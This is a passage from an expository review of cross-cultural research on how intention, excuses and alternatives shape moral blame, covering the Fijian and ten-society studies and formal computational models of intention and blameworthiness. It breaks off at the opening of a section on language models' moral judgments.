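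In a comment on the post, Clark Barrett concedes that some or even all of the variation may come from how people interpreted the stories. He says the team chose breadth over a detailed explanation of each local pattern. An experienced ethnographer at each site helped design and translate the stories. Barrett also takes the close correlation between the three ratings as a sign that participants were making moral judgments.

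That suggests the answers were about morality, but it doesn't establish that "bad" is as severe a judgment in Fiji as in California. Sperber would rather have anthropologists first find out which harms people in each place judge differently when they are accidental, before designing experiments to suit. But his suspicion about the middle of the scale can't explain everything, because Yasawans did distinguish between acts when the same study included other excuses.

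### The fire and the knife

In every story in the second set, a man hits somebody on purpose, but usually for a reason that might count as mitigating.

| Why he hits the other man | Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa | Yasawa |
|---|---|---|
| The other man is attacking him (self-defence) | Much milder verdict, even praise | Milder verdict |
| The other man is in the way of a bucket he needs to put out a fire (necessity) | Much milder verdict, and praise in Storozhnitsa | Milder verdict |
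| He thinks he is stopping a fight, but the men are only playing (mistake of fact) | Much milder verdict | No milder |
| He has a history of mental illness (insanity) | Much milder verdict | No milder |
| He believes that hitting weak people toughens them up (different moral beliefs) | No milder | No milder |

Self-defence and necessity lessened blame in all nine societies that heard these stories. The odds of a harsher verdict were 25 times higher for the other stories than for those two. No society excused the man who thought that hitting weak people was good for them. Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020) mention in their reanalysis, *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, that the original researchers collected no answers to this set from the Himba. The Himba results are consistent with the weak moral intent hypothesis only because high intent affected their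 verdicts on at least one of the four wrongs.

Both men hit somebody deliberately, but Yasawans made allowance for the one who had to get past somebody to reach a fire and not for the one who misunderstood what he saw. The man at the fire apparently had no better alternative, which suggests that lacking an alternative might be a better candidate for a universal excuse than lacking a bad intention.

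The stories don't isolate the effect of alternatives, though, because the fire also changes the man's motive. He wants to save something rather than hurt someone, and a listener could approve of that motive without asking what else he might have done. To separate the two, researchers could keep the fire and put a second bucket within easy reach. If only his motive matters, people should still excuse him for hitting the man in front of the first bucket.

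Bystanders can also see a fire or a knife, but not a false belief or a mental illness. Yasawans may have been following a rule such as judging the situation and ignoring the agent's thoughts, which would produce all four of their verdicts on self-defence, necessity, mistake and insanity. People can see that one man is attacking another without inferring what either is thinking, although Curtin and colleagues assume that accepting a mitigating factor involves thinking about the agent's mind.

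Insanity also seems to count against the idea that people everywhere excuse those who could not have acted otherwise. Listeners in Yasawa did not judge a man more leniently for being severely mentally ill, though they may not have thought his illness left him unable to stop himself. At most, these results support a narrower universal claim, that people judge a harmful act less bad when the other options were worse.

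Even that may have exceptions outside the experiment. Barrett and Saxe note that in many societies with blood revenge, a victim's family may retaliate even against someone who killed in self-defence. According to an 1889 source used by Curtin and colleagues, the Kazakhs required a man who unintentionally killed his attacker to pay blood money. But people can demand payment for a death without thinking that the killer did wrong.

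### Yasawans and Indo-Fijians

The ten-society study included accidents but no failed attempts, so it could not show whether people think a bad intention or a bad outcome is worse. *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies* (McNamara, Willard and colleagues, 2019) added failed attempts and compared 151 Yasawans with 219 Indo-Fijians and 561 Canadians and Americans. Indo-Fijians descend largely from labourers whom the British brought from India between 1879 and 1912. Like Yasawans, they live in Fiji, rely on relatives in hard times and have a strong sense of hierarchy. But Yasawans have a norm against speculating about other people's thoughts, which Indo-Fijians do not share. If close-knit communal life by itself made intention matter less, the two groups should judge alike.

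The table gives average differences in points on a five-point scale.

| Comparison | Yasawans | Indo-Fijians | North Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt against accident: badness | 0.20 less bad | 0.85 worse | 0.50 worse |
| Failed attempt against accident: punishment | 0.15 less | 0.55 more | 0.46 more |
| Intentional harm against accident: badness | 0.29 worse | 1.36 worse | 0.66 worse |
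| Intentional harm against accident: punishment | 0.39 more | 1.18 more | 0.40 more |

Only the Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts. The difference is small, and for punishment it is borderline. They still took intention into account, judging intentional harm worse than accidental harm.

McNamara and colleagues describe North Americans as unusually focused on intention, but the table only partly supports this. On punishment, Yasawans distinguished intentional harm from accidents as sharply as North Americans did, and Indo-Fijians gave intention the most weight in every row. The Indo-Fijian figures may be inflated, because this group rated the accidents' outcomes as slightly positive, and an accident that seems harmless is easy to excuse. Still, a communal way of life doesn't necessarily make people judge by outcome.

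The Yasawans also doubted that the accidents were entirely accidental. When asked whether the person had acted on purpose or by accident, they gave answers close to the midpoint, more than a point less "accidental" than either of the other groups. They did see accidents as less intentional than failed or successful attempts. McNamara and colleagues point out that Yasawan beliefs about sorcery trace some illnesses and deaths to hidden human intentions. Part of the Yasawans' severity may therefore reflect suspicion that the harm was intended, rather than indifference to intention.

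### Reminding people of thoughts

In a second study, McNamara and colleagues tested whether Yasawans would give intention more weight if they were first prompted to think about thoughts. Before each story, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students answered questions about either the thoughts God wants people to have or avoid, or the actions God wants them to take or avoid. For half of their stories, the Yasawans answered questions about local ancestor spirits instead of God.

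Yasawans rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse and 0.97 points more deserving of punishment after thinking about thoughts than after thinking about actions. Thinking about thoughts also led them to want more punishment for failed attempts than for accidents. Their judgments of accidents did not change significantly, so the questions made bad intentions count more against people but did not make innocent intentions a better excuse. The questions hardly affected the Canadians' judgments.

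This is good evidence against the idea that Yasawans *cannot* judge by intention, since a few questions are unlikely to teach adults a new mental skill. It is less clear why the questions worked. McNamara and colleagues suggest that the questions made thoughts more salient. But the participants had also just listed thoughts that God or the spirits disapprove of, and said whether they would be punished for them. Answering such questions is close to being told that a bad thought can itself be an offence, which is the principle needed to condemn a failed attempt. The questions may also have made it acceptable to discuss a subject that people normally avoid.

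No group judged the stories without first answering questions, so the study can't show whether thinking about thoughts raised the importance of intention or thinking about actions lowered it. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the large differences suggest. The test of whether the questions affected the two populations differently across story types was significant for judgments of badness but not of punishment.

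### The opacity of other minds

Anthropologists call norms like the Yasawan one "opacity of mind" and have described them mostly in the Pacific, but also in parts of Central America and the Arctic. People in these communities often say that nobody can know what is in another person's head, and some consider it improper to guess in public. Curtin and colleagues cite Schieffelin's work among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea. When Bosavi children mention feelings, adults correct them by naming what anyone can see, for example that someone is crying rather than sad.

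When adults correct children for talking about minds, it is evidence that adults discourage such talk, but also that children start it without much encouragement. If children needed adults to teach them to think about minds, there would be less of this talk to correct.

A norm against stating other people's thoughts doesn't necessarily stop people from considering them. Rumsey, whose work Barrett and Saxe discuss, studied the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea. In records of their legal disputes, people almost never attribute a particular thought to someone else, and they argue that only God could know a person's reasons. Yet Ku Waru parents and children talk about lying and deceit much more than comparable North American families do. Rumsey concludes that the norm makes people sceptical of what others say about their own intentions. For example, they might doubt a man who claims that he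 took the bag by mistake, because he would say so whether or not it was true.

This changes what an experiment measures. The stories state the man's intention as a fact, which nobody in a real dispute can do. Participants who are used to discounting claims about intention may discount this one too. That could explain the Yasawans' answers about whether accidents were accidental, but the idea comes from Rumsey's account of the Ku Waru, and the Yasawans may have had other reasons.

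### Strict liability and kinship

Ethnographers have also recorded how communities deal with real killings. Curtin and colleagues searched an archive of ethnographies covering 146 societies for evidence of strict liability. The archive had enough information on only 38 of them. Strict liability was present in 16 of these and absent in 12, and the other 10 were intermediate or unclear.

Among the Suku of Congo, a killer's group had to hand over two slaves whether the death was planned or accidental. The Nivkh of Siberia took revenge even for accidents. The Eastern Toraja of Indonesia were an intermediate case. One man cut his companion's leg at night, thinking it was an eel, and had to pay two buffaloes after the companion bled to death. In some Igbo communities in Nigeria, accidental killing and murder carried the same penalty because people believed that only someone who had already offended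 the earth deity would kill by accident.

The figure of 16 in 38 does not show that 42% of the world's societies ignored intention, because nothing is known about the other 108 and a Western ethnographer may be more likely to write down a rule that seems strange. Three-quarters of the cases of strict liability involved a death, so they are weak evidence about lesser wrongs. Some codings are debatable. The Northern Paiute of the United States count as having strict liability because they demanded payment for accidental killings too. But according to the same source, families were more likely to accept payment for an accident than for a murder, so intention evidently mattered to them.

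Curtin and colleagues think kinship explains the difference. In societies where kinship is what they call intensive, people live among extended family, often marry cousins and belong to clans that own land and defend their members. They can predict what a neighbour will do from his obligations, so they have less to gain from working out his private wishes. Judging by outcome may also keep the peace. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, the two clans will disagree about whether it was an accident, each favouring its own member, but they can agree on the outcome.

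The archive data did not confirm this. A society one standard deviation higher in kinship intensity had about 1.4 times the odds of strict liability, but the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 3.2, so the true relationship could be negative. The ten-society stories gave stronger results. Where kinship was more intensive, intent made less difference to verdicts on theft, hitting and poisoning, and mitigating factors excused less. Verdicts on high- and low-intent acts differed by 1.35 standard deviations in Los Angeles and 1.80 in Storozhnitsa, the two societies with the least intensive kinship, but by 0.08 in Yasawa.

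Those results are less certain than they look. Kinship intensity has only one value per society, so there are effectively ten observations, however many stories people judged. The statistical model accounts for differences in how harsh societies are overall, but not for differences in how much intention matters that are caused by something other than kinship, so it probably understates the margin of error. The pattern barely changes without Los Angeles, but that analysis still includes Storozhnitsa, the other Western community. Schooling seems unlikely to explain the pattern instead, because Yasawans spend far longer at school than the Hadza or Himba but give intention less weight.

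Other evidence is mixed. Indo-Fijians depend heavily on kin but judged mainly by intention. Kupfer and colleagues mention the Turkana of East Africa, who, before punishing a man accused of deserting a cattle raid, discuss whether he acted out of cowardice. People in a society with demanding obligations can still want to know why someone failed to meet them.

### Society against context

Such cases fit Barrett and Saxe's view that the weight people give intention depends mostly on context. They add that people everywhere disregard intention in similar contexts.

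Many people in Madagascar believe that incest brings failed crops, accidents and the deaths of children, whether or not the couple know that they are related. Innocent people suffer, and others must share the cost of the ritual that repairs the damage. Astuti and Bloch found that the same adults distinguish clearly between accidents and deliberate harm when someone breaks a neighbour's bucket or kills a neighbour's chicken. An accident calls for an apology and a replacement, while a deliberate act leads to a village assembly and heavier damages. An anthropologist who asked only about incest would have wrongly concluded that the Malagasy ignore intention when they judge wrongdoing in general.

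Whether intention counts also depends on the purpose of the judgment. Village courts among the Enga of Papua New Guinea try to restore good relations, so they order compensation without examining intention. A culprit's family and community usually help to pay, but not if he keeps offending. The courts pass serious or repeated cases to the formal justice system, which does require evidence of intention.

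Some apparent disagreements about intention may be disagreements about what counts as reasonable care. People who depend on scarce water may think that nobody should put anything into a shared well without being certain what it is. They could agree with Angelenos that honest mistakes are excusable and still condemn the man with the insecticide, because he had the easy alternative of leaving the well alone.

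Barrett and Saxe also point out that, by the ten-society study's estimates, the variation in verdicts between stories within societies was about twice the variation in the effect of intention across societies.

| Source of variation | Estimated variance | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Story by society | 0.64 | Societies disagree about which wrongs are worst |
| Intention by society | 0.26 | Intention matters more in some societies |
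| Intention by story | 0.25 | Intention matters more for some wrongs |
| Intention by story by society (separate analysis) | 0.23 | Societies disagree about which wrongs intention matters for |

The relevant figures for intention, 0.26 and 0.25, are nearly equal, so societies differed in the weight they gave intention about as much as stories did. The figure of 0.64 is more than twice as large, but it doesn't measure the effect of intention. It would be just as large if Angelenos saw little wrong with eating dog, the Hadza condemned eating snake, and nobody cared whether the man knew what he was eating.

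A variance of 0.26 is also large enough to matter. High intent would multiply the odds of a harsher verdict by about three in a society one standard deviation below the average, and by about eight in a society one above it. All these estimates are rough because they come from only ten societies and four stories, and different stories could easily change them.

The last row gives Barrett and Saxe more support, since it suggests that the weight a society puts on intention varies with the type of wrong. The data on excuses support them better still. The variance between mitigating factors was 3.13, compared with 0.73 for societies' disagreements about them. Societies largely agreed on which excuses were good, much as people in 42 countries put the trolley cases in the same order, but they differed in how far they accepted those excuses. So the data support the claims that context matters everywhere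 and that some of its effects are shared, but not the claim that context matters more than society when people weigh intention.

Societies may also differ in which part of intention they weigh. In *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility*, Plaks, Fortune and colleagues (2016) distinguish having the goal in mind during an act from performing the act with awareness and control. In one of their stories, Barbara plans to poison her husband and is thinking about killing him when he dies of an allergy to a second dish instead. In another, she deliberately pours the poison that kills him, but killing him is not prominent in her mind at that moment. When the goal was more prominent, North Americans held her more responsible than Chinese and South Asian participants did. When control over the act was more prominent, the difference disappeared or reversed. Plaks and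 colleagues found a similar contrast between American men and women, so such differences also arise within a country. An experiment that varies only one of these elements could make either group look less interested in intention.

### Children in different societies

If adults learn from their society how much intention should count, children's judgments should develop differently from place to place. In *The development of intent-based moral judgment and moral behavior*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2020) compared 197 German and Chinese children aged three and five. The children watched one puppet do something good or bad to a second puppet, which had behaved well or badly earlier. The first puppet either meant harm or did not. The children judged its action and shared out stickers.

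Chinese three-year-olds took both intention and context into account, while German children showed no sensitivity to intention until they were five. The ages reported for Boston, England and Göttingen therefore don't apply to children everywhere. The earlier age in China is surprising if Western upbringing is what draws attention to intentions. It doesn't show that Chinese adults give intention more weight than German adults do, since the age at which an ability appears can vary independently of the importance people later attach to it.

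McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in which children in more traditional communities passed spoken tests of false belief later than other children, particularly where adults had opacity norms, which discourage talk about other people's thoughts. A child who rarely hears adults discuss beliefs may understand them but still struggle to answer an experimenter's questions about them.

There is less evidence on alternatives and how hard they are to choose. *The consideration of cost in evaluations of moral praiseworthiness among Chinese children* reports that earlier studies of how children consider effort or temptation when they praise a good deed had included only American children.

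Germany and China differ in so many ways that a gap between their three-year-olds is hard to trace to any one difference. Yasawan and Indo-Fijian children would make a better comparison, because they grow up in the same country and adults in both groups depend on their relatives, but the groups have different norms about discussing minds. If the children judged accidents alike at four and differently at ten, those norms would be a plausible cause. If they already differed at four, researchers would have to look at what parents say and do when children are much younger.

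## Formal models that compute intention and blame

Experiments can show that intention and alternatives affect people's judgments, and roughly how much, but they reveal less about how people get from a story to a verdict. Mikhail listed the steps in words, but two readers could follow his list and still disagree about a case. Since 2015, several cognitive scientists and computer scientists have turned such steps into calculations. These give a number for any case, but a person must first describe the case fully.

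Most of these models combine utilities, probabilities and a causal diagram. A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. A plan's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is:

EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose Hank turns a train away from five people and towards one. An arrow runs from the switch to the track the train takes, another from the track to the people the train hits, and others from the people hit to the deaths and to Hank's utility. To work out what would have happened if something had been different, one changes that item in the diagram and follows the arrows from it.

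### Intention as what a plan depends on

In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) assume that agents choose the plan with the highest expected utility. They propose that an agent intends whatever that choice depends on. To test whether the agent intended part of the diagram representing the decision, they delete that part and work out the best plan again. The agent intended it if the best plan changes and deleting any less would have left the plan the same.

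Suppose Hank values every life equally and throwing the switch takes a little effort. If we delete the man on the side track, Hank still throws the switch, so the man's death is a side effect. If we delete the five, he has no reason to make the effort, so he intends to save them.

In the loop case, the train will reach the five unless it hits a man on the way. If we delete the man's death but keep the collision, the train still stops and Hank still throws the switch. If we delete the collision, throwing the switch achieves nothing. Hank therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him. The test separates means from side effects without a rule about either, which fits Cushman and Young's view that people draw the distinction by understanding plans.

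The test also covers plans with several steps. In a new case that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the side-side track, one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can divert the train from the side track to an empty one. The best plan is to throw both switches, which saves all six people. Anyone who judged the first throw alone would condemn it, because it sends the train toward five people instead of one. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to find it permissible because the agent already intends the second throw, but they did not test this prediction with participants.

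### Inferring what the agent values

Observers can see what Hank does, but not what he values. The model therefore reasons backwards from his action, like the model of the infants who watched the elephants:

P(I, D, N | A) ∝ P(A | I) × P(I | D, N) × P(D, N)

Here A is the action, I the agent's intentions, D the agent's desires and N the norms the agent follows, such as putting family first. In practice, a computer generates many possible versions of Hank, works out what each would do, and discards those who would not have thrown the switch. The intentions of the remaining versions serve as the estimate of Hank's intentions.

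A simplified version can be worked by hand. It has 100 possible Hanks, of whom 90 want people to live and 10 want as many deaths as possible. The model adds random noise to how much an agent values each group. If the noise is exponential, a well-meaning Hank has a five-in-six chance of saving five people rather than one, and a malicious Hank has a one-in-six chance of doing so.

| | Five saved, one killed | One saved, five killed |
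|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning Hanks who throw the switch | 75 of 90 | 15 of 90 |
| Malicious Hanks who throw the switch | about 2 of 10 | about 8 of 10 |
| Chance that a Hank who throws it meant to kill | 2% | 36% |
| Predicted share of people who call it permissible | 85% | 37% |

The last row comes from a formula with two parts. If p is the chance that Hank meant harm and Δ is the number of lives saved minus the number lost, then

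intention score = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (1 − p − 0.7)))

lives score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × Δ))

permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

The weight of 0.8 suggests that intention matters far more than the number of lives. But the number of lives also affects p, because killing five people to save one makes Hank look malicious.

To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave 100 online participants 11 versions of the story, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. Hank threw the switch every time. Participants thought his act more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer. They thought it less permissible to kill the brother than a stranger, and less permissible to save the brother when doing so killed more people. In every version, more participants thought Hank acted to save than to kill. When he saved his brother, participants inferred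 that he valued loved ones more than strangers.

The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and at 0.95 with three. The fit is impressive, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tuned the parameters to the same answers they were predicting.

They used the loop only to check that the model ranks it below the ordinary side track, as people do. With the published settings, if the observer is certain that the agent in the loop case intended harm, the intention score is about 0.01, and a net saving of four lives raises permissibility to only 16%. Yet more than half of the people who judged Ned called his act permissible, and support for it across 42 countries was higher still. Different weights might fix this mismatch. The model could also treat intending to hit a man as less serious than intending to kill him, but that would add another adjustable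 number.

### Blame as a missed alternative

Permissibility in that model depends on the agent's intention, and alternatives matter only because they help to reveal it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, instead define a degree of blame that depends directly on what else the agent could have done. For an act a and an alternative a′, they first calculate how much more likely a made the harm:

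δ = max(0, P(harm | a) − P(harm | a′))

They then reduce this if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blame(a, a′) = δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

Here c is the expected cost of an act to the agent, which may be effort, time, distress or danger. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and it determines how much cost reduces blame. The agent's degree of blame is the highest value the formula gives for any alternative.

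Suppose a swimmer is in trouble and a woman on the shore does nothing. The swimmer has a 90% chance of dying without her help and a 10% chance with it, so δ is 0.8. Doing nothing has a cost of 0 for her. Going in has a cost of 1 if the water is shallow and she will only ruin her clothes, or 9 if there is a strong current and she might drown.

| N | Blame when helping costs 1 | Blame when helping costs 9 |
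|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| So large that cost does not count | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When N is 10, the woman who fears the current is almost blameless, but when N is 100, she is nearly as much to blame as a woman who didn't want to get wet. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of this reduction in blame "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. So the formula doesn't determine how much danger people must face for a stranger, and two societies could disagree about that while using the same formula. It does imply that blame never falls when the rescuer has less to lose, and that blame never exceeds the difference the rescue would have made, and researchers could test both predictions.

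Adding an option can greatly change the degree of blame. With N at 10, the degree of blame for the woman facing the current rises from 0.08 to 0.45 if there is a lifebelt on the shore and throwing it would reduce the chance of death to 40% at a cost of 1.

The formula applies to one outcome at a time and uses the probabilities from before the act, so it gives the two drunk drivers, Hal and Peter, the same degree of blame for the risk of killing someone. This resembles people's judgments of wrongness more than their judgments of punishment, a difference that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge.

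Other results are odder. Someone who turns a train to save five people is fully to blame for the one death, because doing nothing would have prevented it. Ana is fully to blame for the broken car window even if every door was locked, because she could have left the baby in the car and not broken the window. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept the result for the train, and suggest that other people might call the person "responsible" rather than "blameworthy". They think a full judgment of moral responsibility also depends on intention and causation, but they don't say how to combine these with the degree of blame.

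Without intention, the formula can't distinguish the two versions of the case in which hijackers order Bill to shoot his friend Frank. Frank will die whether or not Bill shoots, so δ is zero in both versions, although people hold Bill more responsible if he wanted Frank dead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith instead. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blame is zero, even though he meant to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this is reasonable, and add that nobody can be certain of such a thing in real life.

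The same reasoning assigns little blame to individual members of a group. If a hundred fishermen each believe, correctly, that the other ninety-nine will overfish, no single fisherman can save the stock by stopping, so each is hardly to blame. Yet as a group they could easily have saved it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this "somewhat disconcerting" and leave open how to divide a group's blame among its members.

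Praise needs a different comparison from blame. If Bob could have shot Tom but didn't, nobody praises him for Tom's survival. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare a good act only with the default, which is usually doing nothing, and give praise only for outcomes the agent intended. But other options seem to matter for good outcomes too. Gerstenberg (2018) describes experiments by Johnson and Rips in which people held an agent more responsible for a good outcome if the agent had chosen the best available option than if the agent had chosen an inferior one.

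### A definition of intention, and a student who strains it

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intention, in much the same spirit as the deletion test. Instead of deleting an outcome, they suppose that it will happen anyway and ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act. An agent who does a intends to affect a set of outcomes O if

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have left it)

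for some alternative a′ on a chosen list, and if no smaller set of outcomes would have the same effect. Of the results the agent thought possible, the agent intends the best one. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky cancer operation therefore intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death.

The set must allow more than one outcome because people often have several reasons for an act. Suppose Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and plants a bomb under their table. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Checking each death separately would therefore imply that he intended neither. He loses his reason to act only if both deaths are certain anyway, so he intends both.

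But requiring the smallest set causes problems in other cases. Suppose studying for an exam has a utility of −1 for a student, good grades have a utility of 10, and the job they will get her has a utility of another 10. If she were certain to get the job anyway, she would still study for the grades, but if she were certain to get the grades anyway, the job would follow and she wouldn't study. The smallest set therefore contains only the grades, so by the definition she does not intend to get the job, though most people would surely say that she does.

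Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can repair this by adding the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring to the diagram. The result in the loop case also depends on how the diagram is drawn. If it shows the collision and the death separately, the agent intends only the collision. If it shows them as a single event, because the agent can't imagine one without the other, he intends the death. Two people who agree about everything that happened can therefore reach different conclusions about what the agent intended if they draw the diagram differently.

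### Verdicts from moving shapes

In all these cases, the model takes the agent's possible actions and their consequences as input. *Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) instead starts from what an observer can see. In its animations, a blue agent can push a green patient around while a red fireball moves nearby. The fireball burns the patient but doesn't hurt the agent, and only the agent can see it.

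An earlier theory, Moral Kinematics, linked verdicts directly to visible features such as how far the agent travels. Sosa and colleagues think that observers first use those features to work out what the agent wants. They rely on the naive utility calculus, in which a high cost is a sign of strong motivation. The moral judgment J of an agent who pushes someone into a fireball should therefore rise with the effort spent on the harm:

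J ∝ Σ cost of each action towards the harm

A physics simulation calculates how much force the agent uses. The published version also considers the agent's causal role in the harm. Gerstenberg et al. had found in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment* that people judge the causes of identical events differently when what would have happened otherwise differs.

In the third experiment, 209 people watched 20 clips, and each answered one of four questions. Average ratings of badness correlated at 0.94 with other participants' ratings of the agent's effort, but at only 0.22 with ratings of how far the agent caused the harm. Responsibility ratings depended on both effort and causation, which together predicted them with a correlation of 0.95. Cushman found a similar pattern with written stories, where causing harm mattered more for blame than for wrongness.

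The physics simulation was less successful. The effort it calculated correlated with badness at 0.72, whereas whether the agent moved at all correlated at 0.88. A model using eight visible features predicted new judgments less well than effort ratings did in this experiment, but about as well as effort and causation combined in the second. Observers probably infer what the agent wants, but in scenes this simple a few visual cues can produce nearly the same verdicts.

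The model also requires the agent's goal as an input. Sosa and colleagues count only effort directed at the harm, so that running in circles beforehand doesn't make an agent look more malicious, but this means someone has to decide which movements were part of the attack. Effort can also understate malice, because poisoning a cup of coffee takes no more effort than sweetening it.

### Weights for individuals and cultures

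None of these models allows for systematic differences between societies. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, provide a way to include them. They used data from the Moral Machine website, where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The model describes each option by features such as the number of people, their ages and whether they crossed on a red light. It multiplies each feature by a weight w and adds up the results to get a utility u. The chance that a visitor makes the car swerve is then

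P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[u(swerve) − u(stay)]))

Each person has their own weights, which vary around the average weights of their group:

w(person) ~ Normal(w(group), Σ(group))

The term Σ describes how much members of the group differ and which weights tend to vary together. The model can therefore learn about one Dane partly from other Danes. The idea comes from *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017), which describes how a learner could infer how much weight others give to considerations such as kinship.

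Kim and colleagues used each visitor's first eight decisions to predict the next five. The predictions improved as the researchers added more people to the group, and were better than those of simpler models, including one that treated each visitor separately. Visitors also took longer over dilemmas where the model's prediction was close to 50%, which suggests that the model identifies the choices people find hard.

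Researchers could use a model of this kind to state the moral intent hypothesis exactly. In the strong version, intention would have nearly the same weight in every group, and in the weak version, its weight would be above zero in every group for at least some cases. But Kim and colleagues' features do not include intention, because visitors decide what a car should do and don't judge anyone for a past action. Testing the hypothesis would require stories like those used in the ten societies.

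A single weight for intention per group would still not be enough, because people in Madagascar ignore intention when they judge incest but not when they judge a broken bucket. If Kupfer and colleagues are right that people consider mental states only when it is worth the effort and the social risk, the weight would have to change with the situation, and the model would need to predict when people look for an intention at all.

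### Who lists the alternatives

Adding a lifebelt to the list of options can raise blame from 0.08 to 0.45, so the result depends on who chooses the options. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example in which the list also changes what the agent intends. A man can save Tom and Jim, which would ruin his new shoes, save George and keep them clean, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and helping anybody subtracts 1. He saves George because that is worth 9, while saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he intended to save George, but if we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he intended to protect his shoes as well.

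Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the list of alternatives should sometimes include the option society regards as moral. This seems sensible and fits the evidence that people notice alternatives in which nobody does anything wrong. But it means that the model uses moral opinions as inputs to compute a moral judgment.

An agent also has to think of an alternative before choosing it, which takes time. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe this limit mathematically. Breadth, b, counts the people or groups an agent considers separately and the relationships between them. Depth, H, is how many steps ahead the agent looks. With a limited budget B for thinking,

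αb + βbH^p ≤ B

where α, β and p set how fast the costs rise. An agent who considers more people can't look as far ahead.

In their example, the moderator of an online network can sanction two extremists, or those two and a third person who connects them to moderate users. Sanctioning all three looks better two steps ahead (−0.088 against −0.297) but is worse in the long run (−0.955 against −0.634), because resentment builds up. A moderator who thinks of the three as one group can't choose to sanction only the extremists, however far ahead he looks, because he doesn't consider that option.

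Kanwal and colleagues call the value lost through limited thinking "moral regret". This differs from blame because a moderator with ten seconds to decide may choose badly and still be excused. To derive blame from regret, we would have to specify how much thought the moderator should have given the decision, which raises the question of negligence again.

### Where the probabilities and utilities come from

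These models usually calculate blame from the agent's own probabilities, which gives the wrong answer when the agent is careless. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that he is safe. A doctor may prescribe a drug without reading the warning that it is dangerous for patients with heart disease. If the doctor thinks there is no risk, his degree of blame is zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that we should use the probability he would have assigned to harm if he had read the warning. If that is 30%, and a safe drug was available at the same cost, his degree of blame is 0.3. This result is sensible, but it depends on a prior judgment that he should have read the warning, and the formula doesn't explain how people recognize such negligence.

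Hindsight can also affect the result, even though the formula does not include the actual outcome. Kneer and Machery's participants thought an accident in the bath had been more likely when the boy drowned. If staying in the bathroom would have been safe and almost no trouble, the formula applied to their estimates gives Anna a degree of blame of 0.59 and Beth 0.47 for the same behaviour.

Utilities raise similar problems. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set the value of a brother at 30 strangers for an agent who puts family first, because that number fitted the answers they collected. That number might be quite different among people who depend on their relatives for food and defence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that real agents don't have complete sets of probabilities and utilities, that people will disagree about which ones a reasonable person would have, and that maximizing expected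 utility may not be the right way to choose.

### When the verdict changes the inputs

Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, builds the influence of moral views into the model. The theory, by the psychologist Kurt Gray and his collaborators, is that people see every wrong as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. As a first sketch, Varshney writes wrongness as a product:

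wrongness ∝ intentionality × vulnerability × causality

The multiplication can't be literally right, because it would give a failed poisoning, which causes no harm, zero wrongness. People judge a failed poisoning more harshly than an accidental death. Varshney treats the multiplication as a placeholder and replaces it with an unspecified function, which avoids the problem but makes the theory harder to test.

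The more useful addition is an arrow from the victim's suffering back to the agent's intention, which represents the Knobe effect. Varshney also adds a link between intentionality and vulnerability, because people who see someone as a powerful agent find it harder to see that person as a victim. These links create a loop in the diagram. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions don't allow loops, so they can't represent an observer whose view of the agent's intention changes as the harm becomes clear.

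Varshney presents no new data, but the theory claims that everybody makes the same calculation and that people disagree only because they see different amounts of intention, vulnerability and harm. Some of the evidence from Fiji fits this, since Yasawans judged accidents relatively harshly and also doubted that they were entirely accidental. But if researchers can explain any disagreement by assuming different inputs, no result could count against the claim. To test it, they would have to collect each society's ratings of intention, vulnerability and harm separately, put them into one formula with the same weights everywhere, and see whether it predicts the verdicts. Barrett and colleagues have already collected ratings of intention in ten societies.

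## Whether language models judge by intention and alternatives

A language model is a program trained to predict text, usually with further training, called fine-tuning, that teaches it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. It can read the story about Grace and the powder and reply with a verdict, whereas a formal model needs somebody to write down the agent's options, probabilities and utilities first. Nobody wrote a rule about intention or alternatives into the language model, and its inner workings are hard to interpret, so researchers study what its verdicts depend on by changing the story and seeing how the answer changes.

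### Comparing changes instead of verdicts

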